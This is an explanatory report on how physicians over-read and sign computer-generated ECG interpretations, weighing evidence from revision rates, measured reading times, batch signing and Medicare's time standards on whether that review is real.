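# Do physicians really review computer ECG reports? What revisions, reading times and batch signing can show

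## How a computer ECG report becomes a confirmed one

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from the skin. A technician or nurse attaches ten electrodes to the patient's arms, legs and chest, and a machine records the voltages between them for ten seconds. The standard ECG has twelve leads, each of which measures the voltage along a different direction through the heart, so a problem in one region of the heart muscle tends to appear in only some leads. Physicians use the test to diagnose heart attacks and rhythm disturbances, and to check pacemakers. It is the most common diagnostic procedure in cardiology, according to *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement from three American heart associations.

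The machine also prints a written interpretation before any physician has seen the tracing. Smulyan (2018), in *The Computerized ECG*, put the number of these interpretations in the United States at more than 100 million a year. Hospitals then expect a physician to check the text, correct any errors and sign it, which is called over-reading. The signature proves that somebody closed the report, but it is less clear whether it proves that somebody looked at the tracing.

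### What the program writes

On the tracing, a normal heartbeat begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers of the heart activate. A sharp spike, the QRS complex, follows as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and then a broader T wave appears as the ventricles recover. Kligfield and colleagues divide the computer's work into five steps. First, the program acquires and filters the signal. Second, it finds the beats, separates typical beats from stray ones, and builds an average beat for each lead. Third, it marks where each wave begins and ends. Fourth, it measures heights and intervals. Fifth, it classifies the tracing using rules or statistics.

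The order matters because errors in early steps carry into later ones. The physician's manual for one widely used program, GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program* (2019), describes diagnostic rules that use only a table of stored measurements, not the tracing itself. A misplaced wave boundary or a missed pacemaker pulse can therefore lead to a wrong statement in the report. Pacemaker pulses generally last less than half a millisecond, and Kligfield and colleagues noted that not every system detected them reliably.

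The printed measurements are few:

- the heart rate;
- the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex;
- the QRS duration;
- the QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, with a version adjusted for heart rate (QTc);
- the axis, which is the overall direction of the electrical activity.

The report also contains computer statements, lines of diagnostic text that the program assembles from a fixed library. In GE's library, "Normal sinus rhythm" means the ordinary heartbeat, which starts in the heart's natural pacemaker, and "Atrial fibrillation" means a common irregular one. Conduction statements such as "Left bundle branch block" describe a delay or block in the pathways that carry the signal to the ventricles. "Inferior infarct" means that muscle in the lower wall of the heart has died from lack of blood, and the program can add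 "possibly acute", "old" or "age undetermined" to indicate when this happened. Other statements, such as "Electronic ventricular pacemaker", apply to patients with an implanted device. The program may put "Possible" or "Cannot rule out" before a statement, and a closing line grades the whole tracing, from "Normal ECG" to "Abnormal ECG". The heart associations have tried to reduce this vocabulary. *Summary on the Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Mason and Gettes, 2007) presents a standard list of 117 primary statements that leaves out overlapping terms and terms with little clinical meaning.

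Smulyan thinks the computer reads most normal tracings accurately but makes its own, sometimes critical, errors on abnormal rhythms, pacemakers and infarcts. The way to check for such errors depends on the type of statement. An infarct is damage to heart muscle, so GE Healthcare tests infarct statements against evidence from outside the ECG, such as cardiac catheterization, ultrasound or blood enzymes. For rhythm and conduction, the company generally uses a cardiologist's reading as the standard, because better evidence would require recording from inside the heart.

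### From the cart to the medical record

The routine varies between hospitals, and their staff manuals are the best guide to it. Suppose a clinician orders an ECG for a clinic patient with chest discomfort. A nurse records it, and the cart sends the tracing and the computer's text to a central archive. At the clinics of HealthPartners, a health system in Minnesota, the archive is a GE product called MUSE. In *ECG MUSE Procedure*, Bergo, Butala and colleagues (2019) define the report at this stage as unconfirmed, meaning that no provider has yet over-read the machine's interpretation. The printout carries that label, but a preliminary copy still appears in the patient's electronic chart as soon as the archive has it.

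The ordering physician, who has to treat the patient, may well act at this point. In an emergency department, the physician on duty reads the tracing in real time, and a cardiologist provides the final interpretation. *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage*, a study at a single academic hospital, used the cardiologist's interpretation as its standard because that is the commonly accepted choice. The computer's text can also prompt action by itself. The HealthPartners *ECG Acquisition procedure* recommends that staff use it to help decide when to contact the patient's physician urgently.

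Confirmation can come days later. Each week, HealthPartners laboratory staff check the list of unconfirmed tracings and print a new copy for the physician of any that have waited more than a week. A correction made that late cannot change what the ordering physician did on the first day, but it still fixes the record for whoever compares the patient's next ECG with this one.

Meanwhile, the tracing has entered a worklist. At Massachusetts General Hospital, technicians match it to its order, verify the patient's details and send it to a cardiologist's electronic basket (Alam and Muthal, 2019, *MGH MUSE V9 System Overview*). Under Niagara Health's procedure in Ontario, *Physician Interpretation in Cardiovascular*, the technologist or nurse who performed the test assigns it to a physician. Some systems can also load the waiting tracings one after another in a batch queue.

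The confirming physician, who signs the final report and has often never met the patient, opens the tracing and finds the computer's interpretation already in the text box. The software provides on-screen calipers, older ECGs for comparison, a menu of standard phrases and free typing, but a physician who agrees with the computer doesn't need to use any of them. Niagara Health's *ECG, Holter and Stress Testing* describes a system in which the box can also contain an emergency physician's quick first reading. The signature line then changes from "Unconfirmed Report" to "Transcribed by" and a name. A physician who signs that version without editing it accepts the emergency physician's text as well as the computer's.

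At Northern Light Health, a hospital group in Maine, clicking "Sign & Close" makes the report final in the chart and automatically generates the physician's professional fee, according to the group's *ECG Management* (2025). The signature triggers the fee whether or not the physician edits the report. At HealthPartners, the confirmed report overwrites the preliminary one in the chart, although staff can still restore the computer's original wording in MUSE. Researchers studying what physicians changed therefore need archives that keep both versions.

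### Whose reading the log records

In the routine that Bergo and colleagues set out for HealthPartners clinics, the physician named on a report need not be the person who edited it in MUSE. Laboratory staff give the physician a paper printout. The physician writes any changes on it, signs it and returns it. A staff member then types the changes into MUSE, selects the physician as over-reader and presses Confirm. The selected name also appears on any further reports that the staff member confirms. Because the physician reviews the tracing on paper, MUSE cannot record that review. It can record only the staff member's work, so any estimate of reading time based on it would measure the staff member's time instead of the physician's.

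At Massachusetts General, some tracings are marked "confirmed" without a cardiologist's reading. The ECG laboratory sets aside any tracing that arrives without an order, and if no order has turned up after 72 hours, staff confirm it without an interpretation. Tracings from certain hospital units are also marked as not for reading, in part because those units may have their own cardiologists. Staff check the patient's details, confirm the report and bill only for the technical work. Alam and Muthal present these practices as routine, and they probably are, but a study that assumed a physician had read every confirmed ECG would mistakenly include these tracings.

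Clinicians other than cardiologists can sometimes confirm a report, and they may be treating the patient themselves. The primary-care version of Northern Light Health's *ECG Management* (2025) lets suitably certified family physicians sign the final reading, so the physician who orders an ECG can also confirm it. An older edition of the Minnesota manual, HealthPartners' *ECG MUSE Procedure* (2012), also allows advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, to over-read ECGs if doing so is within their scope of practice.

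### What an edit looks like, and how to count it

The report below is invented, with statements from GE's library.

| Part of the report | Computer's version (unconfirmed) | Physician's version (confirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Rate 72; PR 160 ms; QRS 96 ms; QT/QTc 440/482 ms; axis 20° | The same |
| Rhythm | Normal sinus rhythm | Sinus rhythm |
| Infarct | Inferior infarct, age undetermined | No statement |
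| QT interval | No statement | Prolonged QT |
| Overall | Abnormal ECG | Abnormal ECG |

The physician has deleted a diagnosis of a heart attack that the patient may never have had, and added a warning about a long QT interval, which makes some drugs dangerous. Both edits are typical. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) found that physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles deleted "inferior infarct" more often than any other term and added "prolonged QT interval" most often. The physician has also deleted the word "Normal", which doesn't affect anyone's care. Chiu and colleagues counted every textual difference between the two versions, so any one of these changes would have made this a modified report. By that count, physicians modified just under a third of reports.

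A count of changed reports is therefore one measure among several, and the others need different evidence.

| Measure | Definition | What it takes to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Revision rate | Share of computer reports whose text the physician changes before signing | Both versions of the text |
| Computer error rate | Share of computer reports that a careful independent reading finds wrong | The computer's text and a reference reading |
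| Catch rate | Share of wrong computer reports that the physician corrects | Both versions and a reference reading |
| Unneeded-edit rate | Share of correct computer reports that the physician changes anyway, for style, preference or by mistake | Both versions and a reference reading |
| Reading time | Time a physician spends looking at and reporting one tracing | An observer, or software that records when the physician opens and leaves the tracing |
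| Turnaround time | Time from receipt of a tracing to its signed report, including waiting | Two time stamps |

The reference reading is an independent expert reading against which both the computer's and the physician's readings are judged. It takes the most work, because someone has to reread every tracing carefully. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* describes a 2025 comparison of this kind, in which researchers analyzed the ECGs of 526 patients and judged about 39% of the automatic interpretations incorrect. They counted both findings the computer had missed and reported findings that weren't there. Counting only mistakes likely to affect treatment would give a lower figure.

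Reading time is easy to confuse with turnaround time, which also includes the wait before a physician opens the tracing. A physician may spend ten seconds reading a tracing that has waited six days, or five minutes closely studying one whose report comes back within the hour.

The first four measures fit together in a simple way. Write *e* for the computer error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *u* for the unneeded-edit rate. If every edit to a wrong report repairs it, the revision rate *r* is

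*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *u*

Suppose two physicians each review the same 1,000 computer ECG reports, 200 of which are wrong. The first corrects 180 of the wrong reports and rewords 40 of the correct ones. The second corrects only 60 and rewords 160. Both have changed 220 reports, a revision rate of 22%, but the 780 reports they signed unchanged include 20 wrong ones for the first physician and 140 for the second. A revised report can also still contain an error, because a physician can edit the rhythm line and leave a false infarct two lines below.

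### The unchanged report

Professional opinion firmly holds that a physician should read the tracing. Kligfield and colleagues wrote that physicians still had to over-read and confirm computer ECGs, and Schläpfer and Wellens, in *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (2017), called confirmation by an experienced reader essential. Under American payment rules, physicians are also expected to provide a signed written report. However, AAPC's *ED Coding and Reimbursement Alert*, a medical billing newsletter, advises that emergency physicians can probably meet Medicare's requirements by signing the computer's text with a note of agreement, if the hospital's specialists do the same.

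None of this shows whether a physician reviewed a report that was confirmed unchanged. The physician may have studied the tracing, compared it with last year's and agreed with the computer, or may have signed the report without reading it or looking at the tracing, perhaps together with a dozen others in a single action (bulk signing). In both cases, the report has the same words, the same physician's name and the same status in the chart. Telling them apart requires looking at how often the physician changes other reports, how long the tracing stayed open on the screen, or what the physician does when the computer's text is plainly wrong.

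## Evidence from revisions that over-reading is real review

A physician who changes a computer report has at least read its text, and one who adds a finding that the computer missed has probably looked at the tracing as well. The argument that over-reading is real review rests on these inferences and on the pattern of revisions. Physicians change many reports, and the changes cluster where ECG programs make many of their mistakes, which would not happen if physicians only signed.

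In a press release from NewYork-Presbyterian (2005), Paul Kligfield, a cardiologist at the hospital who led the work on the American ECG standards, said of the computer that "alone it is not good enough" and that over-reading "remains mandatory". According to the release, an attending cardiologist had checked every computer-read ECG at the hospital for more than 25 years. This is the hospital's description of its own routine, but the study behind the release reports figures.

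*Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm* (Poon, Okin and Kligfield, 2005) examined a GE program's rhythm statements for 4,297 consecutive tracings. One of two experienced cardiologists over-read each tracing. If that cardiologist disagreed with the computer's statement, the second also reviewed the tracing, and the two reached a consensus. They revised 565 rhythm statements (13.2%). Nearly half of these revisions, 258, were to the 343 tracings with pacemakers. Without those tracings, the revision rate was 7.8%. About half of the remaining revisions concerned the main rhythm, and the other half concerned ectopic beats, which start outside the heart's natural pacemaker.

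The computer was more likely to mistake another rhythm for sinus rhythm than to miss sinus rhythm. It missed only 1.3% of sinus rhythms, but it printed "sinus rhythm" on 9.9% of the tracings that showed something else, and it missed 9.2% of atrial fibrillation. Kligfield warned that such errors can delay treatment, including the blood thinners that prevent clots in atrial fibrillation. He attributed the pacemaker errors mainly to the program's failure to detect the pacemaker's pulses. McLaren (2022), in a review for the website Emergency Medicine Cases, cites another study in which the computer correctly identified 95% of sinus rhythms but only 53.5% of other rhythms.

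The second cardiologist in New York saw only the ECGs on which the first cardiologist disagreed with the computer's rhythm, so the 13.2% leaves out any computer error that the first cardiologist accepted. The two cardiologists were also setting a research standard, which may have made them more careful than a physician with a full worklist. Their figure therefore shows how much attentive readers found to correct in the rhythm line alone, not how often confirming physicians correct reports in routine practice.

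### What physicians changed at Cedars-Sinai

Chiu and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai give the fullest account of over-reading on ordinary days. The hospital recorded 769,088 resting ECGs from 2011 through 2023 in clinics, wards, operating rooms and the emergency department, and GE's 12SL program interpreted them. The researchers excluded reports that no physician had reviewed, as well as physicians who changed nearly everything, such as those who altered more than 95% of their reports. Because a few physicians read most of the hospital's tracings, the team took a random 10,000 from each of the eight who read the most. This left 159,630 reports from 104 physicians, with a median of 177 per physician.

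The team then compared the computer's text with the signed text and tracked 69 diagnostic terms across both. Physicians had changed 49,889 reports (31.3% overall), and the rate fell from 42.2% to 18.4% over the period. They most often added "prolonged QT interval" (2,565 reports), "electronic ventricular pacemaker" (1,826) and "sinus rhythm" (1,619). They most often deleted "inferior infarct" (1,925), "anterior infarct" (1,371) and "sinus rhythm" (1,245). The next table groups all 69 terms, and a report to which a physician added two terms counts twice.

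| Type of term | Times physicians added one | Times physicians deleted one |
|---|---|---|
| Ischemia (poor blood supply) and infarct | 869 | 7,290 |
| Abnormal rhythms | 6,589 | 4,971 |
| Measurements and wave patterns | 4,721 | 3,979 |
| Conduction disorders | 2,183 | 3,972 |
| Premature beats | 1,158 | 2,522 |
| Enlarged or thickened heart chambers | 1,446 | 1,696 |
| Sinus rhythm | 1,619 | 1,245 |
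| Pacemakers | 2,195 | 659 |
| Specific disease patterns | 69 | 682 |

Physicians deleted more than eight ischemia or infarct terms for every one they added, but added more than three pacemaker terms for every one they deleted. Random edits would not produce such lopsided counts, and the pacemaker additions match the weakness that Poon and colleagues had found in an earlier version of GE's software. The physicians also agreed with one another to some extent. The eight heavy readers and the other physicians both added "prolonged QT interval" most often, and both had "inferior infarct" among their three most frequent deletions. A shared departmental habit could explain some of that agreement, but physicians who encountered the same errors would also tend to make the same revisions.

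The changed reports also tended to come from harder tracings, with faster heart rates (86 beats per minute on average, against 80) and wider QRS complexes (102 milliseconds against 97). Chiu and colleagues concluded that physicians "actively reassess and refine automated outputs" and called physician oversight indispensable.

Other comparisons in the same data fit this view less well. If edits followed difficulty, physicians should have changed noticeably more reports in intensive care, but they changed 33.8% there and 32.1% on general wards. Age also fits poorly with the idea that edits simply follow errors. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, the Polish comparison of 526 patients, the computer misread 46.4% of tracings from people aged 60 or over and 31.7% from younger people. Yet at Cedars-Sinai, the patients whose reports physicians changed were on average three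 years younger than the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the Polish team used another manufacturer's device, and ages varied more widely among the changed reports at Cedars-Sinai, so the averages may hide part of the pattern.

The results for experience are also mixed. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of their reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues suggest that experience may bring closer scrutiny or more confidence in overriding the program. That fits the lower rate among the least experienced physicians, but not the drop among the most senior. Eight people supplied half of the sample, so one or two physicians who read many ECGs could also have determined a whole group's rate.

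### How far the percentages can be trusted

Chiu and colleagues counted every textual difference, so the 31.3% includes edits as small as dropping the word "Normal". The table's columns add up to 20,849 additions and 27,016 deletions of diagnostic terms, or 47,865 in all. Since 49,889 reports were changed, at least 2,024 of them must have kept exactly the same diagnostic terms.

The real number is probably much higher, because many corrections involve two terms. A physician who replaces "sinus rhythm" with "atrial fibrillation," for example, makes one deletion and one addition. If reports with a change of diagnosis had two such entries on average, physicians changed a diagnostic term in about 24,000 reports, or 15% of the sample. The rest of the 31.3% would then be changes to wording or to details outside the 69 terms. Some of those details could matter, such as whether an infarct is old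 or recent.

The percentages for single terms need a larger correction. Chiu and colleagues report that physicians removed "inferior infarct" from 32.0% of the computer reports that contained it, and "anterior infarct" from 44.6%, but these percentages cover only the reports that physicians changed. In the counts for "sinus rhythm", 24,526 computer reports lacked the term and 25,363 had it, which adds up to 49,889, exactly the number of changed reports. The calculation leaves out the other 109,741 reports, in which physicians changed nothing and so kept every infarct statement.

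Physicians deleted "inferior infarct" 1,925 times, which implies that about 6,000 of the changed reports originally had the term. If the term was just as common in the unchanged reports, physicians deleted about 10% of all inferior infarct statements. If it was half as common there, they deleted about 15%. Either way, "32%" greatly overstates how often a physician at Cedars-Sinai rejected the diagnosis. The most common additions also look smaller as a share of all reports in the sample. Physicians added "prolonged QT interval" to 1.6% of them and "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1.1%. The direction of the edits stays the same, and it is better evidence than their frequency.

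The sampling also affects the overall rate. Eight physicians account for 80,000 of the 159,630 reports, regardless of how many they actually signed, so 31.3% describes the sample and not the hospital. Excluding the physicians who edited almost everything was reasonable, because we can learn little about any one report from a change that somebody makes to all of them. But Chiu and colleagues describe no similar exclusion for physicians who edited almost nothing, so a physician who signed every report unchanged would have stayed in the study.

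An average revision rate can hide physicians who rarely change a report. Suppose half of the reports went to physicians who changed 60% of them, and the other half to physicians who changed 2.6%. The overall rate would be 31.3%, but it would give almost no evidence of whether the second group ever looked at a tracing. To infer from the changed reports that physicians also reviewed the unchanged ones, we need each physician's revision rate.

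### Edits that require a look at the tracing

Physicians can make some edits without looking at the tracing, and the most common addition, "prolonged QT interval", may be one of them. In *Prolonged QT interval diagnosis suppression by a widely used computerized ECG analysis system*, Garg and Lehmann (2013) explain that many such diagnoses are missing because the program withholds them even after measuring a long QT interval. A physician could then add the diagnosis from the measurement alone. Chiu and colleagues name this suppression as one likely cause of the additions at Cedars-Sinai, and say that other abnormalities in the waveform can trigger it. They also mention cautious thresholds and faulty measurements.

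When the machine suppresses a diagnostic statement, the measurement still appears on the page. A physician who sees a printed QTc of 482 milliseconds can type "Prolonged QT" without measuring anything, and the number is often too high. *Prevalence and predictors of false positive QTc prolongation by the automated measurement* found that the automated QTc was on average 32 milliseconds longer than the manual one. Of 53 ECGs with a long QT interval by the machine's measurement, the machine had suppressed the diagnosis in about three quarters. Manual measurement showed that roughly seven in ten of the long intervals were false positives, whether or not the machine had suppressed the diagnosis.

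The sample is small, but it makes the 2,565 additions at Cedars-Sinai harder to interpret. Some physicians no doubt measured the interval on the tracing and found a real danger. Others may have read only the report and used its printed number to add a conclusion that a careful measurement would have overturned.

Pacemaker additions are better evidence of review. When a program misses the pacemaker's pulses, it can report something quite different. The Polish study includes a 69-year-old man whose paced rhythm appeared in the automatic report as left bundle branch block with a suspected left atrial rhythm. A physician who replaces such text with a pacemaker statement must have spotted the pulses or known about the device from the patient's records or an older ECG, because the printed measurements alone would not be enough to identify it.

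Infarct deletions fall between the two. A physician may delete "inferior infarct" after studying the leads that face the lower wall of the heart, or because the program prints the statement so often that the physician has stopped believing it. The balance of additions and deletions raises further doubt. In the Polish study, two cardiologists verified the readings without seeing the device's text and found that it had missed signs of ischemia or infarct in 43 patients and reported them falsely in 31. By contrast, physicians at Cedars-Sinai, who started from the computer's text, deleted such terms eight times as often as they added them.

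The two programs differ, and GE's may raise more false alarms. But physicians may also find it easier to delete a statement than to notice that one is missing. If so, they could delete many statements and still miss many findings.

### Changes to reports that the computer marked as normal

The cleanest test of this kind uses computer reports that list no abnormal finding for a physician to strike out. In *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department*, Winters, Dhillon and colleagues (2022) collected 989 ECGs from adults whose computer report was normal. The reports read "Normal sinus rhythm, Normal ECG", according to Scott and O'Brien (2022), who summarized the study for the podcast Emergency Medical Minute, so nothing in them prompted a physician to look for trouble. A cardiologist later gave the final interpretation of each tracing.

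The final interpretation differed from the computer's in 184 ECGs (18.6%). Winters and colleagues judged 124 of these differences clinically unimportant and 60 (6.1% of all the ECGs) potentially important. Most of the 60 involved the T wave or the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, where a shortage of blood to the heart muscle (ischemia) often shows. Ten involved possible ischemia, and only three a prolonged QT interval. Apart from those three, a cardiologist could hardly have got these findings from the printed text and numbers, so somebody had looked at the waves.

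This is good evidence that over-reading at that hospital involved real review at least some of the time. It also answers the objection to the Cedars-Sinai figures that physicians may have opened only the reports with alarming text, because a physician who did that would have left nearly all of these unchanged. But the 805 reports on which cardiologist and computer agreed remain ambiguous, and the study had no independent reading to establish who was right about the other 184.

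The differences also had little effect on emergency care. Winters and colleagues wanted to learn whether emergency physicians, who are constantly interrupted to look at new ECGs, could safely leave the normal ones for later. No patient needed cardiac catheterization (threading a tube into the heart's arteries) within four hours of arrival. Later, one patient received stents in an old bypass graft and another had bypass surgery. *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* similarly reports that no patient whose triage ECG had either label turned out to have a heart attack that required emergency catheterization.

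McLaren describes a 50-year-old with chest pain on exertion whose ECG the computer labelled normal. The physicians also missed the problem, and the patient waited 22 hours for treatment of a 99% blocked artery. But most revisions of normal reports have much lower stakes. In the study by Winters and colleagues, two out of three made no clinical difference, even by the researchers' own classification. A physician can review tracings diligently and still make mostly edits that don't matter for the patient.

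### Correcting errors or changing the wording

If revisions mostly repaired errors, experts who don't know who wrote each version of a report should prefer the signed one. In *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation*, Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test at the Mayo Clinic. They gathered three interpretations of each of 500 random ECGs: the 12SL program's, the final one signed by a cardiologist, and one from the team's new AI program. Three heart rhythm specialists graded the unlabelled texts as ideal, acceptable with minor edits, or unacceptable.

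On average, the specialists rated 13.5% of the 12SL reports unacceptable, compared with 6.0% of the signed reports. They rated 63.9% of the 12SL reports ideal, compared with 74.5% of the signed reports. On balance, then, the Mayo cardiologists had improved the text. They also knew the patients' clinical details, which the three specialists did not, so some edits that looked unnecessary to the specialists may have been justified.

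The same grades show how much of the editing is a matter of preference. The specialists would have changed something in about 36% of the computer's reports, close to the 31.3% that physicians changed at Cedars-Sinai. But they thought only 13.5% contained errors requiring revision, even by a strict standard under which they rejected "bundle branch block" if the tracing showed a *right* bundle branch block. A revision rate of about a third is therefore roughly what to expect if physicians edit everything they would have put differently, including many reports that were good enough.

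The specialists also disagreed with one another: one found 2.8% of the signed reports unacceptable and another found 10.6%. Their agreement about which signed reports were acceptable was only 0.22, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, though such scores tend to be low when one of the grades is rare. The strictest specialist rated 65.0% of the computer's reports and 65.2% of the signed ones as ideal. By that specialist's standards, the cardiologists had removed some serious errors but barely changed the share of ideal reports.

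Newer evidence from machine learning supports the view that the edits contain real information. *Beyond Machine Interpretation* (Kwak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used more than two million ECGs that had both a machine reading and an expert one. Peter Okin, who co-wrote the 2005 New York study, also worked on this paper. The team trained some models to predict the machine's labels and others to predict the experts'. The models trained on the experts' labels did better throughout, especially on rare but clinically important conditions.

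If physicians had only signed, the two sets of labels would have been the same, and training on one rather than the other could not have made a difference. But a model can also learn a department's preferred wording, so the gain would be weaker evidence of real review if the researchers scored the models against over-reads from the same department. The advantage on rare conditions is harder to explain by wording. Even so, the result reflects all the edits together, and a minority of careful physicians could have supplied most of what the models learned.

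For judging unchanged reports, the main weakness of the Mayo test is that specialists did not check the ECGs for which all three interpretations were identical. There were 205 of these among the 500 ECGs, and Kashou and colleagues counted them all as ideal. They had trained their AI program on the clinic's own past ECG interpretations. If the 12SL program made a mistake, the cardiologist signed it unchanged and the AI program had learned to make the same mistake, the report was still counted as ideal.

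## Evidence from reading times and batch queues that over-reading is often only signing

Reading time covers every report, including those physicians left unchanged, because even signing without looking takes a second or two. A count of revisions can't show how physicians treated those unchanged reports. The view that over-reading is often only signing rests mainly on short measured reading times. A few seconds are enough to skim the computer's statements and sign, but hardly enough to check them against a twelve-lead tracing.

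### Six seconds per tracing

The central measurement comes from an Urban Institute pilot study that compared Medicare's official times for physicians' services with real ones. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, bases its payments partly on these official times. In *Collecting Empirical Physician Time Data* (2016), Zuckerman, Merrell and colleagues reported on 411 directly observed ECG interpretations. The median interpretation took 6 seconds, while Medicare's fee schedule allowed 5 minutes.

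A physician who spent six seconds looking at the twelve leads one by one would have half a second for each. But the physician also has to read the computer's text. The invented report in the first part of this reference has only nine words of diagnostic text, which most adults read in about two seconds, and a row of measurements. That leaves perhaps four seconds for the tracing and the click.

A fuller check takes extra steps. In the software at Northern Light Health, a physician who wants to compare a tracing with an older one ticks a box beside the earlier date and then clicks a Compare icon. To measure an interval, the physician drags a caliper across the waveform with the mouse. Other hospitals' software differs in detail, but nobody could do much of this, think about the result and sign within six seconds.

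If being observed changed the physicians' behavior, it more likely lengthened the readings than shortened them, which makes the figure harder to dismiss. Physicians usually take more care when they know someone is watching. These physicians also had a financial reason not to hurry, because the study concerned the times on which their own fees were based.

A high revision rate can occur alongside a very short median reading time, so the evidence from revisions is compatible with this view. Suppose the observed physicians edited 31.3% of reports, as at Cedars-Sinai, and every edit took longer than six seconds. The half of readings that took six seconds or less would then all have left the report unchanged. Since 68.7% of all reports would be unchanged, about 73% of those would have been read in six seconds or less. Physicians could therefore work carefully on the reports they change and still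 sign most of the others almost without looking. The 73% is only an illustration, because the calculation combines data from different hospitals.

The 411 readings have serious limits as evidence about physicians in general. They came from three sites that had volunteered, and hospitals that let researchers time their staff may be unusual. The median doesn't show the spread, since it would be the same whether the slowest tenth of readings took fifteen seconds or four minutes. It is also taken over readings, not physicians, so one or two fast readers with long worklists could have determined it, just as eight people supplied half of the Cedars-Sinai sample. Timing is also uncertain when tracings follow one another on a screen, because an observer has to decide when one reading ends and the next begins, and a one-second mistake is a sixth of a six-second reading.

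The researchers also interviewed cardiologists, who said that they rarely measure with calipers but do correct inaccurate reports. Both can be true if the inaccuracies are visible without measuring, but some are not. ECG paper normally runs at 25 millimeters per second, so an error of 32 milliseconds, the average in the QTc study mentioned earlier, covers about 0.8 millimeters on the page. A cardiologist who doesn't use calipers has to trust the machine's number. The cardiologists could also only report correcting the errors they had noticed.

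### Where the five minutes come from

The gap between six seconds and five minutes is not strong evidence of neglect, because there is little reason to believe that a proper reading takes five minutes. MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, criticized how Medicare sets its official times. Medicare relies on surveys that medical specialty societies conduct, and a committee known as the RUC reviews the results. MedPAC objected that few physicians respond, so it is doubtful that the answers are representative. The societies' members also have an interest in longer official times, which support higher fees.

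MedPAC's preferred alternative was to collect data regularly from a group of efficient practices. Medicare could then add up the official times for everything a physician did in a week or month and compare the total with the hours actually worked. The ECG figure would fail this test, because the official time for a cardiologist who signs 100 ECGs in a day is 8 hours and 20 minutes for the ECGs alone.

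Medicare has since started to shorten its official times slightly. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), it cut times and work values by 2.5% for nearly all services that physicians don't bill by the minute, on the grounds that physicians become more efficient over the years. It plans to repeat the adjustment every three years. For a five-minute ECG reading, the cut would be 7.5 seconds, longer than the median reading in the Urban Institute's study.

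The five minutes therefore can't serve as a standard of care. They matter more as an incentive to hurry, because a physician earns the same fee for a six-second reading as for a six-minute one. Having this incentive doesn't show that physicians skip the tracing.

### How much time the computer's text saves

Defenders of over-reading reasonably argue that reading times can be short because the physician starts from the computer's draft. Two experiments measured how much time the draft saves.

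Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), in *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, timed 22 cardiologists as each read 80 ECGs, and scored the readings against an expert benchmark. The ECGs formed 40 pairs with similar clinical findings, and only one ECG in each pair came with the computer's interpretation. This let the researchers compare aided and unaided readings without showing anyone the same ECG twice. The analysis included 1,745 of the 1,760 readings.

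A faster reading isn't necessarily a worse one. With the computer's text, the cardiologists took 28% less time on average, and their interpretations agreed significantly better with the experts'. They also didn't report more false findings.

But a saving of 28% is far too small to explain the Urban Institute's figure. It would cut a five-minute reading to 3 minutes and 36 seconds, while cutting it to six seconds takes a 98% reduction. If a reading takes six seconds with the computer's help and that help saves 28%, the same physician would need only about eight seconds to interpret the tracing and write the report without the computer. Nobody can write up a complicated ECG in eight seconds. Either the computer saves much more time in daily practice than it did in the experiment, or physicians in daily practice skip some of what the experiment's cardiologists did.

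Both are plausible. The cardiologists in 1997 knew that researchers were timing and scoring them, and they had no patients waiting. But Brailer and colleagues found that the text saved the most time on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses. These tracings are easy to recognize but tedious to write up, so much of the saving may have come from less writing rather than less looking. In a modern system, a physician can accept an unchanged draft with one click and write nothing, so the share of time saved could be much larger than 28% without any loss of attention to the tracing.

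A more recent experiment covered a wider range of readers. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, tested 892 people from several countries. Each person interpreted 30 ECGs with a short clinical statement, then the same 30 in a different order with the computer's report added. On the second round they were 52 seconds faster per ECG and their accuracy rose by 15.1%, but their confidence rose by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2.

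The computer's text saved these participants 52 seconds per tracing, so they must have averaged at least that long without it, and probably a good deal longer. The saving alone is almost nine times the median reading time that Zuckerman and colleagues observed. However, the largest groups of participants were resident physicians, allied health professionals, medical students and cardiology fellows (physicians still training in the specialty). The list of groups doesn't include fully trained cardiologists, who do most of the confirming in hospitals.

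The result is also weaker because everybody had already read the same 30 tracings in the first round, so some of the speed and accuracy in the second may have come from memory or practice. Brailer and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched pairs, and theirs is the better experiment for estimating how much time a cardiologist saves, despite its age.

Neither experiment can show that the readers checked the computer's text. A reader who is less accurate than the program can improve by copying it. In the 2023 experiment, medical students gained the most (19.9%) and cardiology fellows the least (10.9%), which we would expect whether the weakest readers copied the most or learned the most from a useful hint. Average agreement with experts can also improve even if readers do worse on the tracings the computer got wrong, which is why other experiments have deliberately given readers incorrect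 text.

### What an expert can see at a glance

The other part of the reply is that a cardiologist who has read tens of thousands of ECGs doesn't go through the leads one by one. An experienced reader may recognize a normal ECG as a whole, the way most people recognize a familiar face. On this account, six seconds is a plausible time for reviewing an ordinary tracing with a correct report, and physicians slow down when something looks wrong.

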